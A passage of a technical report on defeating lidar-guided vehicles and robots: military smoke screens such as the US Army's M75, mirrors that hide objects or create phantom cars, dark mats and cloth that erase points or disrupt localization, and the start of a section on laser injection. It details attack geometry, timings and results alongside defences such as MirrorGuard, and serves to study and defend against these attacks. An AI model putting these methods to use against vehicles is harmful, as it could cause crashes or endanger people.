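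The trials also used smoke that radar can see through. Theatre fog, chemical smoke and cement dust consist of particles much too small to interfere with millimetre waves, while some military smoke contains material that its makers add to block radar too. The robots were small and slow, and they were not under fire. The results apply best to military robots that work in similar conditions, such as the lidar-carrying machines that Teledyne FLIR sells for mapping tunnels and damaged buildings, where smoke lingers and GPS does not reach. Oshkosh's driverless army trucks already carry radar as well as lidar. They should be able to keep their position in ordinary smoke, but radar's coarse picture makes it a poor substitute for lidar in detecting a person or a ditch on the road ahead.

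## Army smoke screens built to block sensors

Radar helps a robot in smoke only if the radar waves get through. The US Army already has smoke generators that can block radar as well as light, and in 2026 it was developing a portable one. The Army's aim is to hide soldiers and vehicles from gunners, cameras and guided weapons, but the smoke also generally blocks lidar, because lidar's infrared light is close in wavelength to visible light.

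### From Soviet smoke to the M75

Harry Diamond Laboratories' *A Proposed Army Structure for the Technical Assessment of Smoke Effectiveness* (1977) describes why the Army worried about smoke in the mid-1970s. Soviet doctrine relied heavily on smoke, which would impair the sensors and weapons that American doctrine relied on, and the Army had neglected its own smoke stocks and tactics. In 1976 the Army appointed a project manager for smoke, and several agencies hurriedly began testing their equipment.

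The laboratory responsible for planning these tests thought earlier ones had been too narrow. Developers had checked how well some devices worked when looking through a cloud, but not from inside one, and nobody had studied how smoke affected movement, supply, command or soldiers' behaviour. The laboratory also wanted tests to cover battlefield fires, exploding shells and the dust that engulfs a tank when it fires its gun. Whether the sensor is inside the cloud matters a great deal for lidar, because particles close to the lens cause the worst false returns.

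The Army later gave up its smoke units again. Carvelli, an Army lieutenant colonel, writes in *Invest in Battlefield Obscuration to Win During Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2025) that a 1994 manual described whole platoons of smoke vehicles. The Chemical Corps, which trained them, no longer counts smoke among its missions. Platoons now have smoke grenades, larger units can fire smoke from mortars and artillery, and armoured vehicles carry launchers that can hide one vehicle once before the crew has to reload. The older M56 Coyote, a smoke generator mounted on a Humvee, could hide a large area from the eye for 90 minutes or from infrared sensors for 30, but few combat units have it.

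Its replacement is the M75 Screening Obscuration Module, a turbine-driven generator about the size of a fuel can. According to the maker's data sheet, L3Harris' *M75 Screening Obscuration Module (SOM)* (2025), it forms a screen more than 204 m long and 12 m high within 95 seconds and sustains it for over 12 minutes without resupply. Soldiers tested the module at Fort Carson in Colorado in 2019 (Biddie, 2019, *Soldiers test new battlefield smoke generating system*), and the U.S. Army's budget plan for 2020 scheduled production to start that year.

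*Behind-the-Scenes SOM Concealment Training* (Marchese, 2026), an official release from September, reports that the M75 reached full operational capability in 2025, meaning that every unit that needs the module has it, has trained on it and can maintain it. Carvelli had complained only months before that it was not widely available. Both statements can be true, since the Army decides which units need one.

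The M75 module does less than the Army first wanted. The U.S. Army's 2018 budget request sought protection against smart weapons from visible light through infrared to radar, but the M75 blocks only visible and near-infrared light, and the other bands are left to later versions. In January 2026 the Army was asking companies whether they could supply a portable generator that covers every band, for a project lasting two to four years, according to Military Aerospace's *Army looking for multispectral smoke screen to hide warfighters* (2026). It was still asking in May and would consider anything from an existing product to a new development, according to G2Xchange's *Multispectral Screening Obscuration Modules (SOM)* (2026).

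At Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, the Army's Chemical Biological Center has tested a version of the module that disrupts battlefield radar, according to *New Army smokescreen disables radar tracking, infrared and more* (Szondy, October 2026). Nobody has announced when soldiers will get it.

### Which sensors a cloud blocks

Smoke that hides a vehicle from the eye can leave it visible to other sensors. Particles block a wave well if they are at least about as large as its wavelength, and poorly if they are much smaller. The droplets in ordinary smoke are comparable in size to the wavelengths of visible light and lidar's near-infrared light. Thermal cameras detect infrared wavelengths roughly ten times longer, so the same cloud affects them much less, and it hardly affects radar.

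| Band | Wavelength | Typical sensors | M75 in service | Version sought in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.4–0.7 micrometres | the eye, daylight cameras | blocks | must block |
| Near infrared | from 0.7 micrometres | night-vision goggles, most car lidars (0.905) | blocks | must block up to 1.2 |
| Short-wave infrared | around 1.55 micrometres | some military lidars | not specified | not requested |
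| Mid infrared | 3–5 micrometres | heat-seeking missiles, some thermal cameras | does not block | must block |
| Far infrared | 8–12 micrometres | most thermal cameras | does not block | must block |
| Millimetre wave | 1–10 millimetres | vehicle and weapon radar | does not block | must block |

The request thus covers the common 905-nanometre lidar but not the 1,550-nanometre kind, so a supplier could meet the specification without testing its smoke at the longer wavelength. The smoke would probably block that wavelength too. In laboratory measurements that Bijelic and colleagues cite, dense fog and smoke weakened light about equally up to 1,500 nanometres, and a cloud that stops light at 1.2 and 3 micrometres is unlikely to be clear in between.

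The Army's larger M56E1 generators already have separate obscurants for visible light, infrared and radar. Danielle Kuhn, who heads the smoke branch at the Chemical Biological Center, expects the M75 to offer a similar choice. In Sandboxx's *The Army is working on a next-gen smokescreen*, she describes a cloud tailored to the type of sensor the enemy is using but declines to explain how it works.

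### How the Army measures a screen

The Chemical Biological Center tests smoke at M-Field, its range at Aberdeen. Nesaw (2019), in *Chemical Biological Center Setting Standards for Obscuration Assessment*, describes the method for smoke grenades that vehicles launch. The team puts black and white boards behind the vehicle, with heating pads on them for thermal cameras, and records how much of the boards disappears, which gives the *effective screening area*. Instruments called transmissometers measure how much of a beam passes through the cloud. The team also corrects the area for wind speed so that it can compare grenades fired on breezy and calm days, but the screen a commander gets in the field still depends on the wind.

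A smoke's transmittance has to be measured separately for each band. *Researchers improve smokes, obscurants technology* (U.S. Army, 2014) reports that the instrument the Army had used in the field for twenty or thirty years could not separate its results by wavelength. Its replacement covers everything from visible light to the far infrared. Researchers developed it while testing a grenade meant to block both visible light and thermal cameras, for which a single figure would have been nearly useless.

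*A Multi-purpose Realistic Haze Benchmark with Quantifiable Haze Levels and Ground Truth* (Narayanan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes the most detailed public record of an Army screen, a set of 1,033 pictures collected at M-Field for testing computer vision. The team used M56E1 generators to cover vehicles, mannequins, traffic cones and barriers with smoke that blocks visible light. Transmissometers with a 625-nanometre red laser recorded transmittance falling from 100% to below 1%. The team matched these readings in time with pictures from a drone flying 15 to 50 m up and from a small ground robot.

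Narayanan and colleagues also give the standard formula for how haze affects a picture, which helps to show why lidar has a harder time than a camera:

light in the picture = t × light from the scene + (1 − t) × light scattered by the haze

Here t is the transmittance. At 10%, the contrast between a black board and a white board is a tenth of what it is in clear air, which is faint but still visible. By the usual definition of visibility, an object only disappears at about 5%. Because lidar light crosses the cloud twice, a lidar that can just detect a wall at 100 m in clear air needs a transmittance of at least 30% to detect the same wall at 30 m. A screen dense enough to hide the Army's boards from a camera should therefore stop such a lidar easily, and the thin edges of the cloud, where a camera still works, may stop it too. The estimate leaves out some effects, such as sunlight glaring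 off the smoke, which makes it harder for the camera to see.

The robot at M-Field carried a 64-laser Ouster lidar that could have tested this, and a mapping program used the lidar's point clouds to locate the robot. But an operator drove the robot by remote control, and the team analysed only the camera images. The team left the other recordings for later work and offered them to other researchers. Comparing the lidar points with the transmittance readings could show how dense a military screen has to be before a lidar can no longer detect a car or a mannequin.

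No army appears to have published a test in which a robot steers by lidar through military smoke and someone measures how far it strays or what it hits. Two studies cited by Bijelic and colleagues characterised OPAL, Neptec's lidar for dust and smoke, in controlled clouds, but they tested only the sensor, not a robot that depends on it. The trials in which robots lost their position, such as the one by Qian and colleagues, used civilian robots in smoke from civilian generators. It is safe to infer from the physics that military smoke would blind a lidar at least as well as civilian smoke does. How a military vehicle would then behave is unknown, because that depends on its software and other sensors.

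### Smoke from above and smoke from robots

A smoke screen between two ground forces doesn't hide them from a drone overhead. In 2022 the Marine Corps asked the Chemical Biological Center for a light, cheap way to protect a vehicle against attack from above. *Army Engineers Provide Obscurant Expertise to Marine Corps* (Coleman, 2022) describes the trial that followed. Engineers mounted smoke grenades on a stand-in for a vehicle, aimed them to cover it from overhead, and flew drones above the cloud to film it in visible and infrared light. John D'Agostino, a mechanical engineer at the center, said the demonstration showed that the technology works. But the center had not yet written up its findings, and the article gives no figures for how much of the vehicle the smoke hid or for how long.

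The trial is more relevant to cameras than to lidar, because most strike drones find their targets by video. Smoke that hides a vehicle from a daylight camera may leave its warm engine visible to a thermal one, which is presumably why the engineers filmed in both bands. The trial included no drone or munition that used lidar.

In an exercise in Germany that June, a robot made the smoke. According to Breaking Defense's *Army's robotic vehicle slipped behind 'enemy' lines in European exercise*, the US Army's experimental Project Origin vehicle got behind the defending force at the Hohenfels training area and released smoke over an airfield. The smoke grounded attack helicopters that were about to take off against an incoming air assault. Todd Willert, the programme's manager, concluded that the robot was as effective in the rear as at the front line.

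The smoke stopped human pilots, so the exercise provides little evidence about how robots perform in smoke. The robot also had an operator, and Willert told allied forces to consider whether to attack the machine, the operator or the radio link between them. He and the other officer who described the result both worked on the Army's robot programmes, and nobody fired live ammunition at the vehicle. Still, the exercise shows how a smoke screen could catch a defender without a soldier having to bring it forward.

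Other robots have since taken on the same job. Mann's *DEVCOM CBC Supports CBRN Technology Capstone Event* (2025) reports that an unmanned ground vehicle carried an M75 at a 2025 event at Aberdeen and screened soldiers practising a river crossing. In Roaten's *US Army fields new breaching obscuration tech*, soldiers describe a cargo drone carrying the module during training at Fort Hood in Texas, and Herrera's *Unseen and unmatched* (2026) shows the same type of drone releasing smoke at Fort Stewart in Georgia. Russia may have gone beyond training. Izvestia's *Закрытые «глаза»*, citing defence ministry sources, reported in January 2026 that Russian troops use small ground robots to lay smoke meant to hide infantry groups from the pilots of Ukrainian video-guided drones. The article gives no evidence of how well this works.

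A ground robot that lays smoke is the first vehicle to drive in it. The operator of a remotely driven robot loses the video picture, and a self-driving robot that steers by lidar would block its own sensor.

### What limits a screen

Wind is the first difficulty. In a wind of 5 metres a second, smoke drifts 300 m in a minute, which is more than the length of an M75 screen, so the generator has to replace the cloud continuously. If the wind changes direction, the smoke blows away from the area it was meant to cover. An account in *Army Chemical Review* of a breaching exercise describes control points that would monitor the wind and call the smoke vehicles to new positions. Smoke over open ground is therefore patchy and moving, unlike smoke that fills a tunnel, and a robot may get a usable scan whenever a gap opens.

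Time and supply also limit smoke screens. Carvelli points out that breaking through a minefield takes minutes, but crossing a river takes hours or days. One M75 would need thirty fills to cover a six-hour crossing. He also considers the 64-pound (29 kg) module too heavy for soldiers on foot. Every smoke shell takes the place of an explosive one. Carvelli wants the Army to buy far more smoke, but he calls it unreasonable to keep a battlefield covered all day, every day.

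An attacker with robots can wait for the smoke to clear. A driverless supply truck that stops for 12 minutes loses little if nobody is shooting at it, but an assault robot that stops in front of a defended position may be destroyed there.

The war in Ukraine offers some evidence about how the size of a screen matters. The U.S. Army's *Failing to Consider Protection in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2025) reports that Russian troops used fog, smoke grenades and burning vegetation to hide their attempt to bridge the Siverskyi Donets river in 2022. Ukrainian drones confirmed the bridging anyway. Carvelli calls the Russian smoke minimal and partly blames the disaster on how little there was. Natural fog worked better in November 2025, when it covered a Russian armoured assault on Novopavlivka that crossed a river by pontoon bridge and got past Ukrainian drones, according to Euromaidan Press's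 *ISW*, citing the Institute for the Study of War. Fog covers a whole district from above and from the side without refuelling, which a dozen smoke generators cannot do. Neither case involved lidar.

Smoke can also blind the army that makes it. The present M75 hides an army from daylight cameras and lidar but lets it see out through its own thermal sights and radar, which is an advantage as long as the enemy doesn't have the same equipment. A cloud that blocks every band removes that advantage, along with the radar fallback of the army's own robots, such as the US Army's driverless trucks. It would leave the research robot built by Mukherjee and colleagues with only its motion sensors. An army with many robots therefore has a reason to use smoke that blocks as few bands as necessary, which Kuhn's tailored cloud would allow if the troops know which sensors the enemy has.

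A smoke cloud 200 m long also shows the enemy that something is happening inside it. An enemy who can't see a target can still fire artillery into the smoke or send more drones to wait at its edges. Carvelli proposes laying smoke at several crossing points at once so that the enemy doesn't know which one is real, but this takes several times as much smoke.

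## Mirrors, foil and dark surfaces

A mirror or a piece of dark cloth needs no fuel and stays where someone puts it, whereas a smoke generator has to keep running because the wind carries its cloud away. Smoke also weakens every beam that crosses it, while a mirror redirects only the beams that strike it. Most of the scan therefore looks as it would on a clear day, so there is no obvious trigger for the robot's software to switch to radar. All the experiments described here are civilian, and most of them concern cars.

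### A hidden cone and a phantom car

In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), Yahia, Alla and colleagues used flat glass mirrors to hide a real object and to create a phantom one. They mounted a 128-laser Ouster lidar on the roof of an electric Kia and ran the tests in a closed campus car park in clear, dry weather.

The hiding experiment was a *removal attack*, which is any method that makes a real object vanish from the point cloud. The team stood a traffic cone half a metre tall 4 m in front of the parked car and placed a mirror between them that was large enough to cover the cone. They tried four set-ups and ran each one twice for ten seconds, which gave about 800 scans. The cone appeared as a dense cluster of points without the mirror but was missing in every set-up with it. The beams bounced off the mirror onto the pavement and came back as ordinary ground, so the driving software marked the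 space as free, whereas a gap in the data might have made cautious software slow down.

The software missed both the cone and the mirror, which was itself an obstacle. But the car stood still in these eight runs, whereas the lidar on a moving car would scan the mirror from a new position each time. The runs are therefore weak evidence of how long the cone would stay hidden from an approaching car. When the team later let the car drive itself, they tested only phantoms, so a collision with a hidden object is inferred rather than observed.

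For the phantom, the team built a larger reflecting surface from mirror tiles. All the mirrors together cost about $60. A driver approached the tiles from about 20 m away at 8 km/h, with two, four or six tiles in three orientations each. False points appeared behind the mirror in all nine combinations, and more tiles gave a denser cluster. The car ran Autoware, an open-source driving program, whose object detector classed the phantom from two tiles as an unknown object. It classed the phantom as a car with 65% confidence for four tiles and 74% for six.

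The team then let Autoware drive, still at 8 km/h, with six tiles in place and a safety driver on board, and the car stopped for the phantom. In some set-ups the phantom appeared only when the car was a few metres away, and it halted abruptly in the middle of its turn. In others the phantom appeared early and the car stopped before reaching the corner. Yahia and colleagues write that the car stopped "in every successful attack", which leaves open how many attempts failed.

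In a traffic simulation, a car braked from over 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the car behind drove into it. This happened in all three set-ups that the team lists, including one where the phantom consisted of only about 25 points. The crash depends as much on the following distance as on the mirror, because a driver farther back would have stopped in time.

### A true measurement of a bent path

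The lidar makes no timing error when it records a phantom. Suppose a beam travels a distance a from the sensor to the mirror and then a distance b from the mirror to some object. The object scatters the light, and part of it returns by the same route. The whole trip is a + b out and b + a back, so the delay is

τ = 2(a + b) ÷ c

The lidar puts this delay into its usual formula, R = c × τ ÷ 2, and gets

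measured distance = a + b

If a mirror is 12 m from the sensor and the reflected object is 5 m from the mirror, the light travels 34 m out and back in about 113 nanoseconds, and the lidar records half that distance, 17 m. That is the correct length of the path, but the lidar calculates the object's position as if the path were straight. It places the point 17 m away in the direction it sent the pulse, which is 5 m behind the mirror, where there may be only grass.

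Every beam that strikes the mirror and then the object produces a point in this way. Together they form the object's mirror image, just as a person sees a room behind a bathroom mirror. The position of each point follows from the geometry:

phantom position = q − 2hn

Here q is the real position of the point on the object, h is its distance from the plane of the mirror, and n is an arrow one metre long that points straight out from the mirror's face. The formula moves the point back through the mirror to the same distance on the other side. The formula agrees well with measurements. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) compared a simulation based on it with a real mirror indoors, and the measured points around the phantom lay a median of 6 cm from the nearest simulated ones.

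The formula does not include the sensor's position. If the mirror and the object both stand still, the phantom also stands still while the vehicle drives past, as a real obstacle would. A program that checks whether an object stays in the same place from scan to scan will accept the phantom as real.

In the car park, some of the beams bounced off the tiles onto the side of the Kia, so the car detected its own reflection and braked. Such a phantom moves when the car moves, and a car driving straight at a mirror would approach its image at twice its own speed.

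Random pulse timing and pulse fingerprinting do not help against a mirror, because they protect against light from other sources and a mirror reflects the sensor's own pulses.

### Checking with another sensor

Yahia and colleagues tested a small thermal camera as a defence. In the hiding set-up, the mirror stood out as a cool rectangle against the warm road. In the phantom set-up, the place where the lidar recorded a car was the same temperature as the ground around it. The team warns that hot weather can remove the contrast, that rain or dirt can cover the lens, and that a small or distant mirror may be hard to make out. A concrete block left outside all night may also be as warm as the ground, so a lack of thermal contrast does not prove that a place is empty.

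They also propose comparing the lidar with an ordinary camera and flagging any object that only one of them detects. They did not build this check, and it may work less well than they expect. They assume that the phantom exists only for the lidar, but a glass mirror also reflects visible light, so a camera mounted beside the lidar should record the same reflected car in the same direction. The mirror also blocks the camera's view of the cone. A camera would still help if its software recognised the mirror by its edges, or if it sat far enough from the lidar to look past the glass.

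Radar is a better candidate because its wavelength is much longer and its view is very different. But a mirror's reflecting layer is metal, which also reflects radar. None of these teams tested whether a mirror that produces a phantom in the lidar also produces one in the radar.

### MirrorGuard

Bouferroum and colleagues, a group that includes Yahia, published a defence in November 2026 that needs no second sensor. MirrorGuard is a program that deletes reflected points before the rest of the driving software receives them. It relies on three physical facts about a mirror, which the 12 m and 5 m example makes easy to follow:

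- **Outline.** A mirror can only produce phantoms in the directions it covers. The phantom at 17 m must lie on a line that runs from the sensor through the mirror's surface.
- **Opacity.** Light cannot pass through the mirror. A beam that meets it at 12 m cannot reach anything at 17 m by a straight path, so a point recorded there must be a reflection.
- **Darkness.** The light strikes the mirror twice and loses some of its power each time. If the mirror reflects 80% of the light, the phantom has at most 64% of the brightness of the real object. In the car-park recordings, phantoms reached only 14 to 17% of the brightness of other objects at the same distance.

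The program first looks for upright, flat surfaces that are brighter than their surroundings, since any of them might be a mirror. It then looks for clusters of points that seem to lie behind such a surface. Once a cluster has passed the tests over several scans, usually four, the program deletes it. Until then, it holds back only the points in suspicious directions, about 5% of a scan, and passes on the rest at once.

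The group tested MirrorGuard on the nine recordings from the phantom experiment. An annotator had labelled the points by hand in 224 scans, so the group could count mistakes. MirrorGuard removed 96.31% of the phantom's points and 483 of the 22.9 million other points. Its precision, the share of deleted points that were reflections, was 98.30%. It needed 59 milliseconds per scan on an ordinary processor, less than the 100 milliseconds between lidar scans.

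MirrorGuard's results are good for a vehicle that has to keep moving. In the three recordings with the most mirror tiles, the phantom lay in the car's path in 41 of 85 scans without MirrorGuard and in one with it. The group also connected Autoware to a driving simulator, where the car stopped for the phantom in all 20 drives without the filter and in none of the 20 with it. When they added a following car whose driver reacts after 1.75 seconds, it hit the car in front in all five drives without the filter and in none with it.

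The three tests support each other. The outline test alone had a precision of only 58.4%, because a real object can also appear in line with a flat surface. Leaving out the darkness test reduced the share of phantom points removed from 96.3% to 89.2%. Bouferroum and colleagues also tried phantoms about twice as bright as the recorded ones, which an attacker who knew how MirrorGuard worked might use. In simulation, MirrorGuard then removed 81.6% of the points, and the car still did not stop.

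Learned filters did worse. The group trained five published neural networks and classifiers on the same recordings. The best one found 98.4% of the phantom points when the mirror's orientation had appeared in its training data, but only 50% when the orientation was outside the training range. Solanki, Beirne and colleagues (2025) used a standard classifier in *ReAL*, an earlier learned defence against shiny surfaces. Bouferroum and colleagues say that team tested it only at short range in a laboratory, with a lidar that scans a single flat plane, and that it does not identify which points are reflections.

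MirrorGuard does not address hidden objects, so it would not have found the cone. It also excludes curved mirrors, moving mirrors, and the effects of weather and lighting. It works only if the mirror is fairly large, brighter than its surroundings and in view for several scans. At 35 km/h the filter missed some simulated phantoms because they appeared in only three scans, although the driving software barely registered those phantoms either. Glass façades and wet roads reflect lidar beams in everyday traffic, but the group leaves dedicated tests of them to later work.

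The filter also delays suspicious points, which reached the driving software 0.73 seconds after their scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for the rest. At 30 km/h a vehicle covers about 6 m in 0.73 seconds. If a soldier steps out from behind a flat, bright panel, the software may detect the soldier half a second later than it would have without the filter.

### A mirror that moves

A stationary phantom does little harm to localization because it is consistent with its stationary surroundings. If the mirror moves, the phantom moves too, and the program that matches successive scans may register this as movement of the robot.

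In *MirrorDrift*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) tested this with a mirror about the size of a wardrobe door. They first added a simulated mirror to lidar recordings from an outdoor route and ran three widely used localization programs on the altered recordings. Then they mounted a lidar on an electric wheelchair, drove it along an outdoor course and had someone move a real mirror by hand, because wind made their motorised device unstable.

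| Program | Uses a motion sensor | No mirror, simulated (m) | Mirror at a random place, simulated (m) | Mirror at a chosen place, simulated (m) | Outdoor test (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | no | 0.06 | 0.43 | 3.31 | 6.03 |
| FAST-LIO2 | yes | 0.20 | 0.43 | 2.29 | 3.46 |
| GLIM | yes | 0.21 | 0.55 | 2.90 | 4.77 |

The figures give the typical distance between the calculated position and the reference path. Nagata and colleagues cite 0.29 m as the sideways error that takes a car out of its lane on a city street, and 0.74 m on a motorway. Every outdoor error is several times larger. The two programs that also use a motion sensor had smaller errors than the lidar-only program, but the errors were still too large to keep a car on a road.

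The mirror worked even though the wheelchair carried a recent car lidar that uses pulse fingerprinting. In simulation, the points that the mirror blocked caused errors of only 0.13 to 0.24 m, and the false points caused almost all of the remaining error.

The outdoor evidence is thin, with one figure for each program and no repeats. The reference path came from a separate drive without the mirror, which adds some uncertainty, though it is unlikely to amount to metres. The person with the mirror also has to know the route in advance, and in simulation a chosen position lost most of its advantage once the mirror was more than 3 m from the vehicle's path. Comparing the random and chosen positions in the table gives a rough idea of how much knowing the route matters.

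Nagata and colleagues recommend a second lidar, satellite positioning or wheel odometry, which measures distance by counting the turns of the wheels. If the wheels have rolled 10 m, that is strong evidence against a calculated movement of 4 m. Most existing methods for filtering out mirror reflections, including MirrorGuard, assume that the mirror stands still.

### Mats that erase the ground

A surface can also cause missing points, rather than false ones, by returning too little light for the lidar to register. Because the received power falls with the square of the distance, the maximum range is proportional to the square root of the surface's reflectivity. A lidar that can only just detect a surface reflecting 80% of the light at 100 m can detect one reflecting 5% only up to 25 m. A dark surface therefore conceals an object mainly at a distance. A mirror lying flat on the road, by contrast,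 reflects the light away from the vehicle at almost any range.

In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) laid three materials on a road, scanned them with five different lidars from up to 14 m away, and counted how many points disappeared compared with bare asphalt. A mirrored sheet erased between 96.5% and 99.8% of the points on average, depending on the lidar. A heat-blocking window film did nearly as well with some lidars but often erased less than half of the points from another. A cloth that absorbs infrared light erased 99.5% of the points from a 16-laser Velodyne, but less than 10% of the points from three of the other lidars at most distances.

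The team then used the mirrored sheet to make a detector report a car that was not there. A real car blocks the beams, so the lidar records no points from the patch of road behind it. Some detectors have learned to associate such gaps with cars, and the sheet creates a similar gap where there is no car.

In the road test, the team recorded 50 lidar scans at each of five distances from the sheet. One widely used detector, PointPillars, reported a car in all scans at 10 m and 98% at 15 m, but in none at 5, 20 or 25 m. A second, SECOND-IoU, reported one in 98% of scans at 10 m and 12% at 20 m, and in none at the other distances. No vehicle drove itself in this test, so Kobayashi and colleagues infer the emergency braking they warn about from the false detections.

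The weakness came mostly from the training data. Both detectors had been trained on KITTI, a collection of German road scenes whose annotators labelled every car they could identify, even if the lidar had barely detected it. Of 28,242 labelled cars, 332 contain no lidar points and about a tenth contain ten or fewer. The sheet had no effect on detectors trained on two other collections, which label only objects with lidar points on them. Relabelling KITTI by a similar rule made the attack much weaker. The attack never worked on a third detector, which looks for objects among individual points rather than in blocks of space.

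The defence is also simple. Kobayashi and colleagues wrote a check that counts the non-ground lidar points inside each reported car and discards the detection if there are too few. With suitable settings, it rejected the false car in all 111 scans they tried and hardly changed the detector's accuracy on ordinary traffic. A stricter setting sometimes discarded real cars, but a camera detected them.

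The team also examined sensor fusion, using the common rule of reporting an object if either the camera or the lidar detects one. The camera detected no car above the sheet, but the system still reported one because the lidar had. A rule that required both sensors to agree would have rejected the false car, but it would also ignore a real obstacle whenever either sensor missed it. Designers have to choose which error they prefer, and an attacker who knows the rule can try to cause the error it makes more likely.

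The mats are fragile. Water droplets spoil the reflection, wind can move the sheet, and cars driving over it bend the backing.

A military robot may not use a detector trained on KITTI, and how armies label their own training data is not public. But off the road, the mat can stop or divert a robot whether or not its software reports a car. Ditches, pools of water and steep drops also leave patches without points, so a cautious robot has to stop or go around.

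### Dark cloth and localization

Dark surfaces can also interfere with localization, which depends on recognisable features such as poles, corners and tree trunks. In *DisorientLiDAR*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran three tests to measure how much a vehicle's position estimate worsens when a few of the most useful features disappear.

The first experiment used recorded drives from the KITTI dataset. The team took three neural networks that match one lidar scan to another, found the places each network relied on most, and deleted the points there. With the most aggressive deletions, the average position error of GeoTransformer, the network that coped best, rose from 0.07 m to 0.68 m. D3Feat's reached 0.54 m. Deleting points from random places did much less damage.

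The second test used Autoware, whose localization program divides the map into blocks, describes the spread of points in each, and finds the position where the new scan fits best, rather than looking for individual features. The team deleted six regions at a crossroads from the scans. The position error was 0.28 m at one point and 0.5 m at the next, and the heading was off by up to 2.9 degrees. An error of half a metre could take a car out of its lane in a city, and the largest heading error would put a vehicle 5 m to the side after 100 m if nothing corrected it. In this test, satellite positioning gradually brought the vehicle back to the right path after it had left the crossroads.

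In the third test, the team hung real cloth that absorbs more than 95% of infrared light. They drove a research vehicle along a road once, looked for a pair of scans where the matching was vulnerable, covered the chosen spots and drove the route again. For GeoTransformer, covering a single spot raised the error between the two scans from 0.13 m to 5.95 m. The program wrongly calculated that the vehicle had hardly moved. A second network's error rose from 1.1 m to 2.3 m, but it had already performed badly without the cloth.

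The striking error of nearly 6 m is the least representative result. Lao and colleagues chose the pair of scans because it was vulnerable, and they had a copy of the matching program, which they used to find the spot to attack. They simulated a vehicle that had no satellite signal and relied on lidar matching alone. A wheel counter or a motion sensor would have shown that the vehicle was moving. They write that driving platforms do not yet use neural networks for localization, so the 0.5 m error from Autoware is a better guide to what a real vehicle would experience.

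They conclude that the attack works on every type of lidar, which goes beyond their evidence. They tested real cloth on only one lidar, a 16-laser Velodyne, and deleted the points in software for the 64-laser and 128-laser sensors. The same Velodyne model was the only sensor on which absorbing cloth worked well for Kobayashi and colleagues. The two teams used different cloths, and one cloth hung upright while the other lay on the road, so the results do not contradict each other. But they do suggest that a cloth's effect on one lidar does not reliably predict its effect on another.

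As a defence, Lao and colleagues retrained the three networks on up to 1,000 examples with deleted regions, which brought their errors close to the original level. They also suggest looking for places where a camera detects an object but the lidar returns nothing. This should work better for cloth than for mirrors, since a black sheet by the roadside is plainly visible in a picture. For poor light, they recommend thermal cameras, because dark cloth warms up in the sun, and radar, which still detects many objects that reflect little infrared light. They did not build or test these sensor combinations.

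### From the car park to the battlefield

Roboticists encountered these effects indoors before anyone used them as an attack. John Rogers, a robotics researcher at Georgia Tech, found that his laser-guided robots could barely navigate corridors lined with black rubber, which protected the walls from collisions but absorbed the laser light, so the robots could not detect the walls. Mirrors made the robots behave as if there were more rooms to explore behind the glass. *Robot War and the Future of Perceptual Deception*, a 2016 essay on the architecture blog BLDGBLOG, quotes Rogers and describes an imagined city under attack by semi-autonomous machines, where residents fit their homes with mirrors, light-absorbing fabrics, screens and smoke so that any robot that enters gets lost.

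The essay is speculation, but its indoor setting is sensible. Buildings usually have no satellite signal inside, robots move slowly there, and doors and corridors limit their routes. The mirror and cloth experiments worked best under these conditions. The most exposed machines would be those that map buildings and tunnels by lidar, such as the Teledyne FLIR drones and ground robots that can carry the Hovermap sensor. A fixed mirror would add a nonexistent room to such a robot's map, and soldiers might plan an entry around that room. The mirror would probably not make the robot lose its position. Dark walls would leave the robot with fewer features to match, much as bare tunnel walls do.

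Damaged buildings are also dusty, and dust on a mirror scatters light back to the sensor, so the mirror begins to register as a wall. The essay's armed intruder may not depend on lidar. Operators of Ukraine's armed ground robots watch through cameras, and a person usually recognises a mirror.

Outdoors, the defender's main difficulty is not knowing where the vehicle will drive. A mirror of 0.6 square metres seen from 20 m away covers about 2 degrees of a lidar's full circle and has no effect elsewhere. A vehicle crossing open country can come from any side, so a defender would need many mirrors to cover a field. The moving mirror also requires a person or machine close to the route at the right time.

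Roads, bridges and lanes cleared through minefields are different, because vehicles have to use them and an observer can learn the route. A localization error of half a metre may also matter more in a cleared lane than in a city street. The driverless trucks in Oshkosh's project follow a crewed truck, which allows a check that a single car can't make. If a following truck detects an obstacle on road that the leading truck has just driven along, there is good reason to suspect a phantom. This check works only if the trucks share their paths and the software compares them with the detected obstacles.

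Driving faster reduces a mirror's effect. A lidar that scans ten times a second takes a new scan every 22 cm at 8 km/h and about every metre at 35 km/h, so a phantom that is visible over 3 m of road appears in about 13 scans at the lower speed and three at the higher. Off-road vehicles often drive slowly, which makes them easier targets than a convoy on a good road. But mud and rain would probably shorten the mirror's life, although no team tested their effect on a standing mirror. A mirror in a field also flashes in the sun, which can reveal it to a drone.

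The delay may be short as well. When the car stopped for its own reflection in simulated drives by Bouferroum and colleagues, it typically stood still for less than a second, and always for less than two, because the phantom shrank as the car drew closer. A lone supply truck would lose almost no time. The stop becomes dangerous if another truck is following closely or if someone has already aimed a weapon at the place where the truck will stop.

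## Laser light aimed at the sensor

A laser aimed at a lidar adds light of its own, whereas a mirror can only redirect the light that the lidar sends out. The laser's operator can therefore choose when to interfere and, with some sensors, what the lidar records. Researchers have worked on this for more than ten years, almost always with civilian car sensors. They began with a bench test at about a metre, and by 2025 they could hide a pedestrian from a car driving at 60 km/h. Over the same period, lidar makers changed their sensors, mainly to keep neighbouring lidars from disturbing each other. These changes stop some attacks but only hinder others.

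### How outside light replaces a return

A simple pulsed lidar can't distinguish its own reflected pulses from another laser's, and light from a laser aimed at the sensor is far stronger than a reflection. If a surface 50 m away reflects half the light that strikes it, a lens 2.5 cm across collects about three hundred-millionths of the original pulse. If a laser shines straight at the sensor and its beam has spread to a metre wide on arrival, the same lens collects about six ten-thousandths of its light, a share 20,000 times as large. Many lidars keep only the strongest return by default, so they record the false pulse and drop the real one.

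An *injection attack* creates a phantom object by sending false laser light to the sensor. The light has to arrive at the right moment for every direction in which the phantom should appear. To fake a wall 20 m ahead, it has to arrive 133 nanoseconds after each of the lidar's own pulses.

A laser removal attack is less demanding, because it only has to move the real points off the object, and it doesn't matter where they go. The false light can make them appear very close to the sensor, where most systems discard points because lidars measure poorly at that range. Or a rapid stream of pulses can scatter them over random distances, leaving noise in which a detector finds no shape it recognises.

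### From a bench to a slow car

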